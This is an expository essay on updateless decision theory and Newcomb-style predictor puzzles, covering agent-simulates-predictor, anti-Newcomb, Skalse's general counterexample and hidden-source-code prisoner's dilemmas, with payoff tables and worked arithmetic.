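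The agent might do better if the human knew more about it. Suppose its rule is to answer 5 with 5 and any higher number with 10. An answer of 10 leaves both players with nothing. A human who can foresee the rule writes 5, and one who can't writes 9. If the agent meets the first kind of human with probability *t*, the rule earns 5*t* dollars on average, while always giving way earns $1. The rule is therefore better when *t* is above 0.2. This threshold is far higher than the 0.001 in the usual Newcomb problem, so an agent that bargains this way needs an opponent with a fairly good idea of how it decides.

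### When the ability to simulate is a disadvantage

Game theorists have a more general account of why the better predictor can lose. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), study games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do, and then makes the best reply. One of their examples has these payoffs, with the simulator's listed first:

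| | Other player goes left | Other player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator goes up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator goes down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player goes left, because left gives them more whatever the simulator does. The simulator goes down and gets 2. But if the simulator is sure to simulate the other player, the other player can go right, knowing that the simulator's best reply is up. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player gets 2. In effect, the simulated player moves first, like the human who writes 9.

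Kovařík and colleagues prove that the simulated player always gets to lead like this when simulating slightly raises the simulator's payoff. If simulating leaves that payoff unchanged or lowers it, the original outcome of this game remains an equilibrium, because the simulator can choose not to simulate. A UDT agent that automatically searches every proof doesn't have that choice, so it behaves like a simulator whose payoff rises when it simulates.

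The ability to simulate can also help both sides. In another of their examples, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI manage it. If the company instructs the AI honestly, she and the company gain $25,000 each, but it could instead instruct the AI to take $150,000. Without simulation, Alice doesn't trust the company and walks away. If she can test the AI in simulation for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the company is honest 93% of the time, and Alice tests the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Her expected gain is 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250, and the company's is $25,000. This requires that the AI can't detect the test or react to it. Walking away is still an equilibrium, so being able to test the AI doesn't guarantee cooperation.

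Their analysis assumes that a player who has looked always makes the best reply to what it saw. They point out that this limits their results, since it excludes threats that would leave the player worse off if carried out. Every proposed remedy for the agent-simulates-predictor problem is meant to remove this same assumption.

### Ignoring what one has proved

The simplest remedy is for the agent to run the simulation and ignore the result, since the proof of the forecast does no harm until the agent uses it. An agent might also prove, for example, that relying on any proof above a certain length leads to only $1,000. Slepnev's formal agent can't act on such a warning, because it takes whatever act appears in the first suitable proof it finds. One suggestion is to let proofs include their own length as a premise, so that the agent can compare the payoffs of relying on short and long ones.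 It's unclear whether this works, and its proposer didn't claim to know.

The agent also needs a way to tell which proofs to ignore. If it ignores everything it learns about forecasts, it will take one box even against a predictor that fills every box without examining anyone, and lose $1,000 unnecessarily. That loss is small compared with a million dollars, but the same habit could cause larger losses in other games. The agent should ignore a forecast only when the forecast depends on its own procedure. To know that, it has to work out what the predictor would have done if the procedure had been different, which is what it failed to prove in the first place.

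### Deciding before the simulation is finished

Another remedy is for the agent to stop thinking sooner. This works in some cases of the related limited predictor problem, where the predictor runs the agent's program for N steps and assumes two-boxing if the program hasn't finished. An agent that tracks its own running time can treat that time as part of its choice. It looks for a proof that returning "one-box" within N steps leads to $1,000,000, and returns "one-box" as soon as it finds one.

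Whether the agent finds this proof in time depends on how easily the number N can be described. If N is enormous but has a short definition, such as a tower of powers of ten, the proof is short and the agent has plenty of time. If N is a large number with no pattern, the predictor's program has to contain it in full, which takes about log₂ N bits. A proof about the program has to include the program, so it is at least that long. There are about N strings of that length, and an agent that tries them one by one won't find the proof before the predictor gives up, even though the agent has ample power to make the right choice. If N is around a million, for example, writing it takes 20 bits, and there are about a million strings of 20 bits.

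A more flexible agent would spread its decision over time. The predictor might be slower than the agent but assign probabilities to mathematical claims and improve them as it runs. Such a predictor can't follow the agent's whole deliberation, but it may be able to follow the beginning. If the agent decides to one-box at that stage, the predictor can detect this and fill the box, and the agent can go on calculating other things.

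The agent still has to discover that deciding early leads to better outcomes. It could spend the first part of its time on smaller, similar problems and notice that predictable one-boxers do well. It might notice too late, in which case it should probably take both boxes. An agent that meets the same predictor many times could also learn from experience that avoiding long calculations and taking one box leads to full boxes. This helps only if the agent cares enough about later rounds, and it gives no reason to one-box in a final round. If both sides know which round is the last, the reason to cooperate may disappear in that round and then in each earlier one, back to the first.

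Drescher amended his problem in two ways to defeat early decisions. In one version, the agent must write out a full simulation of the predictor before it says "one box" or "two boxes", and gets nothing if it doesn't. In the other, the complete simulation is the key to an encrypted description of the problem, so the agent doesn't know the rules until it has computed the forecast. An agent that makes good choices only by thinking less would fail both. These cases are contrived, but they show that stopping early doesn't fix the agent's underlying mistake, which is in how it uses a forecast it sometimes can't avoid having.

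### Choosing a policy before calculating

UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy before taking any observations into account, and an agent can treat calculations the same way. After a little thought, it chooses how to respond to whatever its longer calculations show, then sticks to that choice. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, it has four policies to choose from. The table assumes that the predictor can work out the agent's policy and that it leaves the box empty if it can't prove what the agent will do.

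| Policy | What the predictor does | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever the simulation shows | Deduces one-boxing and fills the box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes whatever the simulation shows | Deduces two-boxing and leaves the box empty | $1,000 |
| Take one box if the simulation shows it full, both if empty | Would be right with either forecast | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Take both boxes if the simulation shows the opaque one full, one if empty | Would be wrong with either forecast, so leaves the box empty | $0 |

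Taking one box whatever the simulation shows is the best of these, and the agent can see this before it simulates anything. The remedy also works for Drescher's first amendment if a policy can be a program, because the agent can adopt the program "simulate the predictor, write out the result, then say 'one box'" before it starts simulating. Encrypted rules are harder to handle because the agent has to choose a policy without knowing what game it is in. The policy therefore has to be very general, such as acting as it would have wanted a predictor to expect.

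How well such a policy works depends on the agent's beliefs. If the agent chooses after a second's thought, it relies on the beliefs it has formed by then, and the best current theory of uncertainty about mathematics guarantees good beliefs in the long run but almost nothing about early ones. This may not matter much in Newcomb's problem, because the prizes are so unequal that even a crude estimate of *a* − *b* will usually fall on the correct side of 0.001. Errors matter more in the number-writing game, because the tough rule is worth using only if more than a fifth of opponents foresee it, and an agent that overestimates this share gets nothing when it could have had $1.

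Researchers have not agreed on how long the agent should think before it chooses. More thought gives it better beliefs, but thinking is also a way of updating, and an agent that thinks too long will compute the forecast and face Drescher's problem again. The agent could use an early policy to decide when to think further, but it would then have to rely on its early beliefs to judge how bad those beliefs are.

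Choosing early is an attractive remedy against a predictor that only aims to be right, but against another agent with its own aims it can leave both sides worse off. In the number-writing game, the human wins by settling on 9 before the agent can respond. If two UDT agents both try this, their numbers add up to 18 and neither gets anything. Punishment raises a similar problem. Suppose one agent can cheat another, which can then punish the cheater at some cost to itself. If the potential victim has a policy of punishing, a cheater that can predict this should be deterred. But the cheater can reason the same way and adopt a policy of cheating whatever it predicts, hoping the victim will foresee this and give up on punishment. Each side therefore has an incentive to fix its policy before the other does, while it knows as little as possible.

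### Whether the problem is fair

Some people think UDT doesn't need a remedy because agent simulates predictor isn't a proper decision problem. According to one argument, a decision theory takes a description of the world and the agent's preferences and produces a strategy, which specifies an action for each observation. The world then takes the strategy and produces an outcome. On this view a predictor is part of the world, so it may examine the agent's strategy but not the decision theory that produced it. Drescher's predictor breaks this rule by reasoning from the decision theory.

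This would rule out too much. Drescher's predictor uses the theory only to find out what the agent will do, and its payouts depend on the forecast and the choice. It would give the million to any agent it could show to be a one-boxer, whatever theory that agent followed, so it seems to pass the usual test for a fair problem. An agent's designer could hardly dismiss the problem because the predictor studied the agent's theory instead of observing its behavior.

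Another defence is that two-boxing is correct. To an agent that has simulated it, the predictor might as well be a rock with a forecast written on it, since nothing the agent does now will alter the forecast. Drescher agrees that the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision in UDT's sense of "depend", but he replies that this definition is what is in dispute, and that UDT's own verdict is no reason to accept it.

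Drescher seems to be right about this. UDT's defenders reject the same argument when causal decision theorists make it about an ordinary opaque box, whose contents the agent also can't change. If UDT's defenders accept it once the agent has computed the prediction, they need to explain why doing that arithmetic should matter more than looking inside the box.

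## Predictors that respond to which decision procedure the agent runs

Drescher's predictor studied the agent's decision theory only in order to predict the agent's choice. Other predictors might reward or punish agents for the theory itself. In the puzzle "Discrimination", the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the agent runs a certain theory, and otherwise puts $1,000,000 in it. If the theory is UDT, a UDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while a CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000.

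The UDT agent should take both boxes whether or not the predictor can tell which agents run UDT, because the agent's output doesn't affect the contents of the box. The ignorance assumption seems to help the agent by preventing the predictor from singling it out. That protection would be worth $1,000,000, but only a designer who picks the agent's procedure before the predictor inspects it could act on the difference. The assumption might not protect the agent's money, though, since a predictor could single out the agent by comparing S with a list of banned program texts, without recognising it as UDT.

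### What the payoffs depend on

| What the payoffs depend on | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The act the agent performs | The agent picks up a $5 note or a $10 note and keeps it. | No theory does better than CDT. |
| What the agent chooses or would choose | Newcomb's problem | CDT can fall behind. |
| The procedure behind the choice | Discrimination | Agents that make the same choice get different amounts. |

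Past results can't always show whether an agent's payoff depends only on what it chooses. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. Perhaps only the choice of vaccine matters, or perhaps B makes people with one gene ill for a month and people with another gene ill for a day, and everyone who has tried B so far had the first gene. To find out, we have to look at the mechanism that produces the payoffs and check whether it uses any fact about the agent apart from its choice. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem does use such a fact, but only in a footnote, where the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to decide by tossing a coin.

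Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because how or why someone takes one box makes no difference to the predictor. They grant that no theory can beat all others in every setting, since a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT. They claim only that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

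In one of their examples, the agent gains from having a predictable procedure. A blackmailer has information whose publication would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent pays her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents would pay, so she blackmails them. An FDT agent would refuse, so she doesn't blackmail it if she predicts this correctly. If the probability that she wrongly expects payment is *e*, refusing costs the agent *e* × $1,000,000 on average, which is less than the $1,000 payment as long as *e* is below 0.001.

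A UDT agent would refuse for the same reason, but only if the blackmailer's decision depends on the agent's procedure. If she has never heard of UDT and assumes that everyone pays, she will start the program whatever S would return. Refusing would then cost the agent $1,000,000, so it should pay, even though this leaves it $1,000 poorer.

### The anti-Newcomb problem

In the anti-Newcomb problem, the predictor works out what a UDT agent would do in the player's place and fills the opaque box if that agent would take one box. It never examines the player, so in Dai's notation the first test uses `Omega_Predict(UDT, X)` instead of `Omega_Predict(S, X)`, whoever is playing.

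For a UDT player, this is just Newcomb's problem. If the player returned "two-box", the simulated UDT agent would too, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The UDT player therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT player can work out that the simulated agent takes one box, so it takes both and gets $1,001,000. If the transparent box held $999,000, the UDT player would still get $1,000,000, but the CDT player would get $1,999,000. A UDT agent that could rewrite itself as a different kind of agent before playing would do so.

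This predictor knows nothing about the player, so the ignorance assumption can be true of it. The UDT agent does worse because the predictor's model happens to compute the same function as S. If the agent reasoned that an ignorant predictor's forecast can't depend on the agent's output, it would take both boxes. The simulated agent would reason the same way, so the predictor would leave the box empty, costing the player $999,000.

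Some readers doubt that the problem makes sense when the predictor announces that it has already simulated an agent in "this problem". If the predictor always tells the truth, the simulated agent heard the same announcement, which requires an earlier simulation, and so on without end. The predictor can avoid this by announcing that either it has run the simulation or the listener is in it. The agent doesn't learn its own output in advance, so the whole program can finish in finite time.

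One proposed repair changes how the agent identifies itself. The repaired agent asks which program its designer, or an earlier version of itself, should have built, instead of looking for everything that computes the same function as its source code. In the anti-Newcomb problem, the predictor forecasts what UDT would do, whatever the designer builds, so the designer should build a two-boxer. But a predictor can also simulate the repaired procedure, which still takes both boxes because the forecast again doesn't depend on what the designer builds.

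| | UDT player | CDT player | Repaired player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor simulates UDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor simulates the repaired procedure | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The repaired agent never gets less than another player in the same row. Critics point out that it could get $1,000,000 in the second row by taking one box, because the simulation would do the same. Its defenders reply that a designer who knows that the simulated procedure takes both boxes gains nothing by building a one-boxer. This reply closely resembles the usual argument for two-boxing, applied to the designer instead of the agent. It treats the procedure's output as settled while the designer is still deciding what the procedure should be. The critics seem to be right if the aim is to get as much money as possible, though the repair works here if the aim is never to do worse than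 a rival in the same room.

### Ten boxes

The anti-Newcomb problem was originally posed against timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. TDT agents choose as if they were setting the output of the computation they run. In a companion puzzle, the player may take one of ten boxes, only one of which contains $1,000,000. Beforehand, the predictor repeatedly simulates a TDT agent in the same situation and puts the money in the box that agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie.

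The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the least likely box has a probability of at most 0.1. A TDT player has the same probabilities as the simulation, so it has at most a 10% chance of finding the money. It does best by choosing each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie for least likely, and the predictor puts the money in box 1. A CDT player can work this out, take box 1 and get $1,000,000, while the TDT player averages $100,000. With a thousand boxes, the TDT player would average $1,000.

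The rule resembles the one in Hoang's impossibility theorem, except that his predictor uses the player's own beliefs about its choice. The tie-break matters too, because a CDT player would also have only a 10% chance if the predictor broke ties using a clock that no player could see.

### A bad problem for every theory

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows how to design a similar puzzle for any theory T. The player may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if T permits taking it in this problem, and otherwise contains $2,000. The player knows all this.

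| What T permits | Opaque box | Payout for a follower of T | Payout for a suitable rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the last row, the rival always takes the transparent box, so it never does worse than T's follower and may do better. The argument assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one act. Adding an exception to T doesn't help, because the amended theory has its own version of the problem. If the theory's advice depends on the player's initial probabilities, the rule for filling the box can depend on them too.

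Suppose T is UDT. The agent gets nothing if S returns "opaque" and $1,000 if S returns "transparent", so it takes the transparent box while the other holds $2,000. As Skalse stresses, someone could set up the boxes without knowing which theory the player follows. They need only compute what T recommends, which must be possible if anyone is to use T. So a UDT agent can end up with less than a rival even if nobody knows that it runs UDT.

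This is a diagonal argument, a method of showing that no list or rule can cover every case. In a formal version for agents that search for proofs, the program for the problem works out what T would do and gives a player the best payoff only for doing something else. Still, for every provably fair problem in this setting, adding some finite set of true axioms to Peano arithmetic lets Slepnev's proof-based UDT choose optimally. But the agent with the extra axioms is a different program, so the same argument applies to it.

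Programs that read each other's code face a similar limit. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) considers a program that cooperates with every opponent except one particular program, X. Nothing X does can get that program to cooperate with it. Even among "modal agents", which decide based on what they can prove about each other, for any two that behave differently there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other.

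Another program there, JustBot, cooperates with an opponent exactly when that opponent would cooperate with FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate in return. JustBot responds to the opponent's behavior and ignores the decision theory behind it. But that behavior belongs to a different game, the one against FairBot, and how the opponent treats JustBot makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition would therefore class the game against JustBot as unfair.

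### Random bits the predictor cannot see

An agent can sometimes do better against a hostile predictor by being unpredictable. Suppose a predictor simulates you and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes your simulation didn't take. You get nothing if you always take the same box as the simulation, but you get $50 on average if you and the simulation each choose by tossing a separate fair coin.

Yudkowsky and Soares show how much such a coin can be worth in their version of Death in Damascus. Death has perfectly predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and will be waiting there. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo would cost it $1,000. For $1, it can buy a truly random coin that would give it a 50% chance of escaping. A CDT agent refuses. It knows that Death will find it, but when it compares acts it treats Death's location as independent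 of its own, so it acts as if it already had at least an even chance of escaping.

Randomness also helps against some predictors that use a model of T. Suppose a predictor penalises a player for making the same choice between two options as a simulated follower of T. If T requires choosing at random with equal probabilities, every player matches the simulation half the time, so no rival has an advantage. This doesn't work against Skalse's boxes, because their contents depend on what T permits rather than on how a coin lands. It doesn't work with ten boxes either, because the predictor uses the probabilities themselves.

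A harder case combines both kinds of prediction. The predictor copies the player, runs the copies many times and records how often they choose each option. It does the same with a standard follower of T, then penalises the player if the two sets of frequencies are close. A follower of T can't avoid the penalty by using a separate coin, because both sets of runs will have the same frequencies.

The proposed defence is to give all copies of the agent the same random bits and hide those bits from the rest of the universe. A designer might put them in the agent as a password before the predictor copies it. The password could select one of ten frequencies for choosing the first option: 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The copies share the player's password, so they all use the player's frequency. A standard follower of T with its own random password would use that frequency only one time in ten.

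This assumes only that the predictor can't read the password. The predictor may know that the agent runs UDT and may have read the rest of its code. The agent is then protected from predictors that treat it as a typical member of its kind, but not from the predictor in Discrimination, which only needs to detect the agent's decision theory.

A password does not always help with ten boxes either. Suppose each agent has one random bit, and agents with a 0 always take box 1 while agents with a 1 always take box 2. The predictor puts the money in box 2 if it simulates an agent with a 0, and in box 1 if it simulates an agent with a 1. The player wins whenever its bit differs from the simulated agent's, so its chance rises from 10% to 50%. But if the predictor runs the simulation many times with a new random bit each time, it sees boxes 1 and 2 chosen equally often and puts the money in box 3. The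 player then gets nothing, and no other use of a password could raise its chance above 10% against this predictor.

In Newcomb's problem, hiding the agent's password from Omega doesn't make Omega's prediction less accurate, because the agent takes one box whatever its password is. Omega can copy the agent with the password inside, run the copy and see it take one box. This is part of the reply to the objection that hiding information from Omega defeats the purpose of having a predictor. The other part is that theorists want a procedure that does as well as possible on a wide class of problems, which still includes Newcomb's problem.

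The reply seems right about Newcomb's problem, but the objection has more force in the case that called for a password. A predictor that could read the password could give it to the standard follower of T, and the frequencies would match again. The predictor might not even need to read it, because if a password selects a frequency, anyone who watches enough copies can learn the frequency and thus the part of the password that matters. The defence therefore works only if the predictor can neither look inside the agent nor use what it learns.

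### Two programs with hidden source code

In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai and Yudkowsky argued in 2009 about whether hidden code breaks the link between two similar agents. Dai expects the human designers of two AIs with hidden code to want their programs to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because the designers' own decisions are independent. They would also want their programs to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

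A TDT program would defect only if it believed that its opponent didn't run TDT, or that their choices were independent even though both did. If both programs do run TDT, the first belief would be false, so the designers would have to plant it. Dai doesn't see how they could produce the second belief. He instead proposes an "exceptionless" procedure, which computes the complete table of responses that its creator would have chosen using the creator's own decision theory, and follows that table. Dai conjectures that if the creator follows CDT, the program will take one box in Newcomb's problem but defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

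Dai argues that knowing the other program uses the same theory isn't enough to justify cooperating if neither program can prove what its code is. Yudkowsky replies that Dai is already predicting hidden code when he argues that nearly everyone will defect. If we watched three encounters between distant civilisations and both sides cooperated each time, we would expect cooperation in a fourth. The civilisations couldn't have influenced one another, so we would be relying on a similarity in how they reason.

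In Yudkowsky's account, a TDT agent cooperates, even with another TDT agent, only if its doing so makes the other's cooperation sufficiently more likely. Suppose each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and the other player gets nothing. If a share *t* of possible opponents compute the same function as the agent and the rest always defect, cooperating is worth 3*t* dollars on average and defecting is worth $1, so the agent should cooperate if *t* is greater than one third. If the rest always cooperate instead, cooperating is worth $3 and defecting is worth 5 − 4*t* dollars on average, so *t* has to be greater than one half.

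Both men therefore seem partly right. Agents can have good reason to cooperate without reading each other's code, but sharing a decision theory guarantees this only if they also have suitable beliefs about each other. Dai thought few designers would follow TDT, partly because evolution was unlikely to have produced it, so a TDT program would probably defect against an alien program of unknown origin.

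Dai also claims that if nobody can tell an exceptionless program from a TDT program before play, the exceptionless one can't do worse. If the opponent cooperates with the same probability *c* against both programs, cooperating is worth 3*c* dollars and defecting 1 + 4*c*, so the defector earns 1 + *c* dollars more. Dai illustrates this with a player whose brain lesion makes him defect without affecting his other abilities. Because nobody notices the lesion, he takes everyone else's money.

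Yudkowsky answers that holding the opponent's choice constant is like holding the contents of the box constant in Newcomb's problem, and so "presumes the answer". Dai replies that this uses TDT's reasoning before the agent has adopted TDT. He also qualifies his claim by noting that a world full of exceptionless programs will do worse than a world full of TDT programs. With the payoffs above, each program would get $1 instead of $3.

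The claim holds for a hidden change to one program, such as a lesion, when the opponent's reasoning stays the same. But this doesn't mean a designer should choose the exceptionless program, because if the other designer reasons the same way, any argument that persuades one to build a defector will also persuade the other. The reasoning that produced two programs can be correlated even when the programs can't be told apart.

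### Whether to set these problems aside

The main reason to call such problems unfair is that every theory loses in some of them, so a loss in a problem built around UDT tells us little about how well UDT makes decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a game that punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of an FDT agent. They suggest comparing an FDT agent's result in that game with a CDT agent's result in the matching game, where the copy is of a CDT agent. But they say they don't know how to find the matching game in a principled way, or whether one always exists.

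It is also hard to define fairness so that it excludes these games. In Skalse's problem, the boxes have the same contents for every player, and the payout depends only on which box the player takes. By the usual test, this looks even fairer than Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer can say that one-boxers get rich in Newcomb's problem because the predictor gave them better options, but Skalse points out that a follower of T has the same options as its rivals, including the one that wins the money.

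One could argue that the players still face different problems because they know different things. A follower of T who knows its own theory can assign different probabilities to the box's contents, given each act, than a rival would. Skalse accepts that this might answer the argument, but notes that it would also rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. If EDT and CDT agents know their theories well enough to predict their own choices, they also have different beliefs about the opaque box. A defender of UDT who gave this reply could no longer say that one-boxers do better than two-boxers in the same problem.

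Another response is that T is right to take the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But the rival who takes $2,000 hardly seems to be making a mistake either, so which act is rational would depend on which theory the player already follows. Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that the players face different problems.

Some writers would rather ask which problems an agent is likely to meet than whether those problems are fair. A UDT agent gets $999,000 more than a CDT agent in the ordinary Newcomb problem and $1,000 less in the anti-Newcomb problem, so CDT comes out ahead only if the agent meets the anti-Newcomb problem more than 999 times as often. The ten-box game is more worrying because, if the predictor simulates UDT, a UDT agent averages $900,000 less than a CDT agent. About eleven such games would cancel the advantage from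 ten ordinary Newcomb problems. Predictors are also more likely to simulate a theory that many agents follow, so UDT agents might face these games more often as UDT became more popular.

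## Whether an agent that weighs every possible universe can adopt the assumption

Some of the predictors on a UDT agent's list of universes know that it runs UDT. No published source seems to have asked what this does to the ignorance assumption, but Dai's theory supplies the premises of an argument against it. Reconstructed, the argument runs as follows:

1. The list includes universes whose predictor has the agent's code, knows that the code implements UDT, and uses this knowledge in its forecast.
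2. The agent doesn't remove any universe from the list when it receives its input.
3. A universe affects the agent's choice in proportion to its weight.
4. So "no predictor ever knows" can mean at most that predictors who know have very little weight.

The first premise requires nothing unusual, because whoever wrote S knows that it implements UDT, and in some universes that programmer also fills the boxes. The second premise is the updateless rule from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, under which every universe keeps its original weight.

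The third premise holds for an agent that adds up its results across universes. If the prizes and the accuracy of the forecast stay the same, halving a universe's weight halves its effect. The premise would fail for an agent with unusual preferences that span universes, such as wanting at least one copy of itself somewhere to become rich.

### Adding up the predictors

Suppose the agent receives the same input in every universe, so it must make the same choice in all of them, and suppose the prizes are the usual ones. Matching predictors, with total weight *w*, always forecast what the agent's procedure returns. Contrary predictors, with total weight *u*, always forecast the opposite. The rest are independent, meaning their forecasts would be the same whatever the procedure returned. Let *c* be the share of independent predictors, by weight, that forecast one-boxing.

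If the agent returns "one-box", the matching predictors fill the box and the contrary ones don't. If it returns "two-box", the reverse happens. The probabilities of a full box are therefore

*a* = *w* + (1 − *w* − *u*) × *c*

*b* = *u* + (1 − *w* − *u*) × *c*

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the independent predictors' contribution, however generous they are, and leaves *a* − *b* = *w* − *u*. By the rule for a single predictor, the agent should take one box when *w* − *u* is greater than 0.001.

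| *w* | *u* | *w* − *u* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0005 | Both boxes, by $500 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | One box, by $9,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | Both boxes, by $11,000 |

A fairly reliable predictor adds only part of its weight to *w* − *u*. For example, one that is right 99% of the time about both kinds of agent adds 0.98 of its weight.

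Knowing that the agent runs UDT doesn't settle which group a predictor belongs to:

| | Knows that the agent runs UDT | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Deduces the agent's choice from the theory | Runs the code in a sealed machine |
| Contrary | Deduces the choice, then forecasts the opposite out of spite | Runs the code but misreads each output as the other one |
| Independent | Expects every UDT agent to take both boxes | Tosses a coin |

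A predictor that expects every UDT agent to two-box gives the agent no reason to take one box, because it would leave the opaque box empty whatever S returned. This predictor is the easiest to misjudge, since it knows which theory the agent follows and its forecast may be correct.

An agent that adopts the ignorance assumption gives zero weight to every predictor that knows the agent runs UDT. Often this doesn't change the agent's choice. If sealed machines have a weight of 0.01 and there are no contrary predictors, the agent takes one box with or without the assumption. But suppose sealed machines have a weight of only 0.0003, and matching predictors that know the agent runs UDT have a weight of 0.002. One-boxing is then better by $1,300, but adopting the assumption lowers *w* to about 0.0003, so the agent takes both boxes.

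The assumption can also cause the opposite mistake. If sealed machines have a weight of 0.01 and spiteful predictors who know the theory have a weight of 0.02, the agent should take both boxes. An agent that ignored the spiteful predictors would take one box and get $11,000 less on average than if it took both.

### A forecast made by accident

Omega may not know whose choice it is predicting. In the forum post *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, Omega draws a program at random from a huge finite pool, runs it, and fills the opaque box if that program takes one box. The program that then plays is almost certainly a different one. The player learns whether the two programs are the same, but Omega always runs the drawn program on an input indicating that they are.

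When the player sees a match, Omega has run the player's own code on the player's own input, so this looks like the ordinary Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor. Yet a programmer who had to choose a player in advance would send one that always takes both boxes. That player never earns less than a second program that takes one box on seeing a match and both otherwise. If Omega draws the second program, the box is full, and the constant two-boxer gets $1,001,000 while the second program gets $1,000,000. For every other draw, the two earn the same.

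Readers explained this by pointing out that the pool also contains the player's "evil twin", a program that makes the opposite choice on seeing a match. One reader worked through a pool that contains only a player and its twin, both of which take two boxes when they don't see a match:

| The player's choice on seeing a match | Omega draws the player | Omega draws the twin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
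| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |

Omega is as likely to draw the twin as the player, so *w* and *u* are equal here. The same should hold in the full pool, because swapping the two outputs of any program in it gives another that Omega is just as likely to draw.

*Lucky Omega Problem*, a later post by the same author, turns the puzzle into a kind of prisoner's dilemma. The Programmer sends in a general-purpose reasoning agent that tries to maximise the Programmer's payoff, and Omega draws a program, X, at random. The agent gets a truthful "YES" or "NO" to the question of whether X has the same source code, while X always gets "YES". In this case, the agent also gets "YES". The Programmer receives nothing if only the agent cooperates, something if neither does, more if both do, and most if only X does.

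| Procedure | Reasoning | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, allowing for doubt about which program it is | X always sees "YES" and the player hardly ever does, so the agent is probably X. | Cooperate |
| FDT | The agent's function determines what X does, and perhaps also what the player does. | Cooperate |
| A variant based on logical links between programs | Many programs in the pool decide in the same way, and the Programmer gains if they all cooperate. | Cooperate |
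| UDT | The Programmer would have wanted to send a program that never cooperates. | Don't cooperate |

All three procedures that cooperate imply that the Programmer should have sent a program that never cooperates. The post treats this as a dilemma. If the agent should cooperate, a crude program can do better than a perfect reasoner even though nobody is trying to predict that reasoner in particular. If the agent shouldn't cooperate, a forecast can match its choice exactly, as a matter of pure logic, and still give the agent no reason to act differently. The post suggests that a forecast may matter only if it shares a common cause with the choice.

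One commenter replies that the post mixes up two problems. If we assume a match, Omega is by definition a perfect predictor and the agent should cooperate. If we don't, X is a random program whose behaviour is uncorrelated with the agent's. The commenter thinks it is "totally up for grabs" which of these the agent should optimise for, but favours assuming the match because the agent has never known anything else. Asked whether this also means refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging, the commenter says they would probably still pay if the "coin" were a hard enough mathematical question, but not if it were 1 + 1 = 2. Another commenter thinks UDT's answer is correct and sees nothing odd about it.

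The first commenter is right that there are two problems, but a UDT agent can't choose between them because it doesn't update on seeing "YES". The twin also explains the agent's answer without common causes. If the agent cooperates on seeing "YES", the Programmer gains in the universe where X is the agent, because both programs cooperate instead of neither. In the universe where X is the twin, the Programmer loses the highest payoff. That loss is larger than the gain, and the two universes have about the same weight.

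So an accidental forecast can still matter. Suppose that Omega draws 1% of its programs from a drawer that contains only copies of S and the rest from a balanced pool, and that the player gets no information about the draw. Then *w* − *u* is 0.01, and S should take one box in the boxes version, for an average gain of $9,000, even though Omega still doesn't know whom it is forecasting. With the original pool, the forecast matters very little because a match is so unlikely. As one reader pointed out, the slightest suspicion that Omega favours some programs as players would matter far more.

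### Stipulations and observations

Someone who writes a puzzle can stipulate that the predictor is ignorant. In the forum discussion *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, one reader explains that thought experiments normally specify the agent's prior probabilities in this way. An agent with a broad prior can't take the predictor's ignorance for granted. It pays Omega in counterfactual mugging only because muggers are more likely to exist than "anti-muggers", which reward agents for refusing to pay.

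Suppose an anti-mugger gives $10,000 to any agent that would refuse to pay a mugger. Let *m* be the weight of universes with a mugger and *n* the weight of universes with an anti-mugger. Paying gains *m* × (½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100) = *m* × $4,950, and gives up *n* × $10,000. The agent should pay only if *m* is more than about 2.02 times *n*. This would hold even if the agent proved that its own universe has no anti-mugger, because the anti-muggers in other universes would keep their weight.

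A sentence like "the predictor has never heard of UDT" can therefore be used in two ways. It can specify which universes the reader should count, which makes the predictor's ignorance true by definition. Or it can be part of the agent's input, in which case it doesn't change the list of universes. The objection that a puzzle may stipulate ignorance is therefore correct for the reader, but it doesn't give the agent a general right to assume ignorance.

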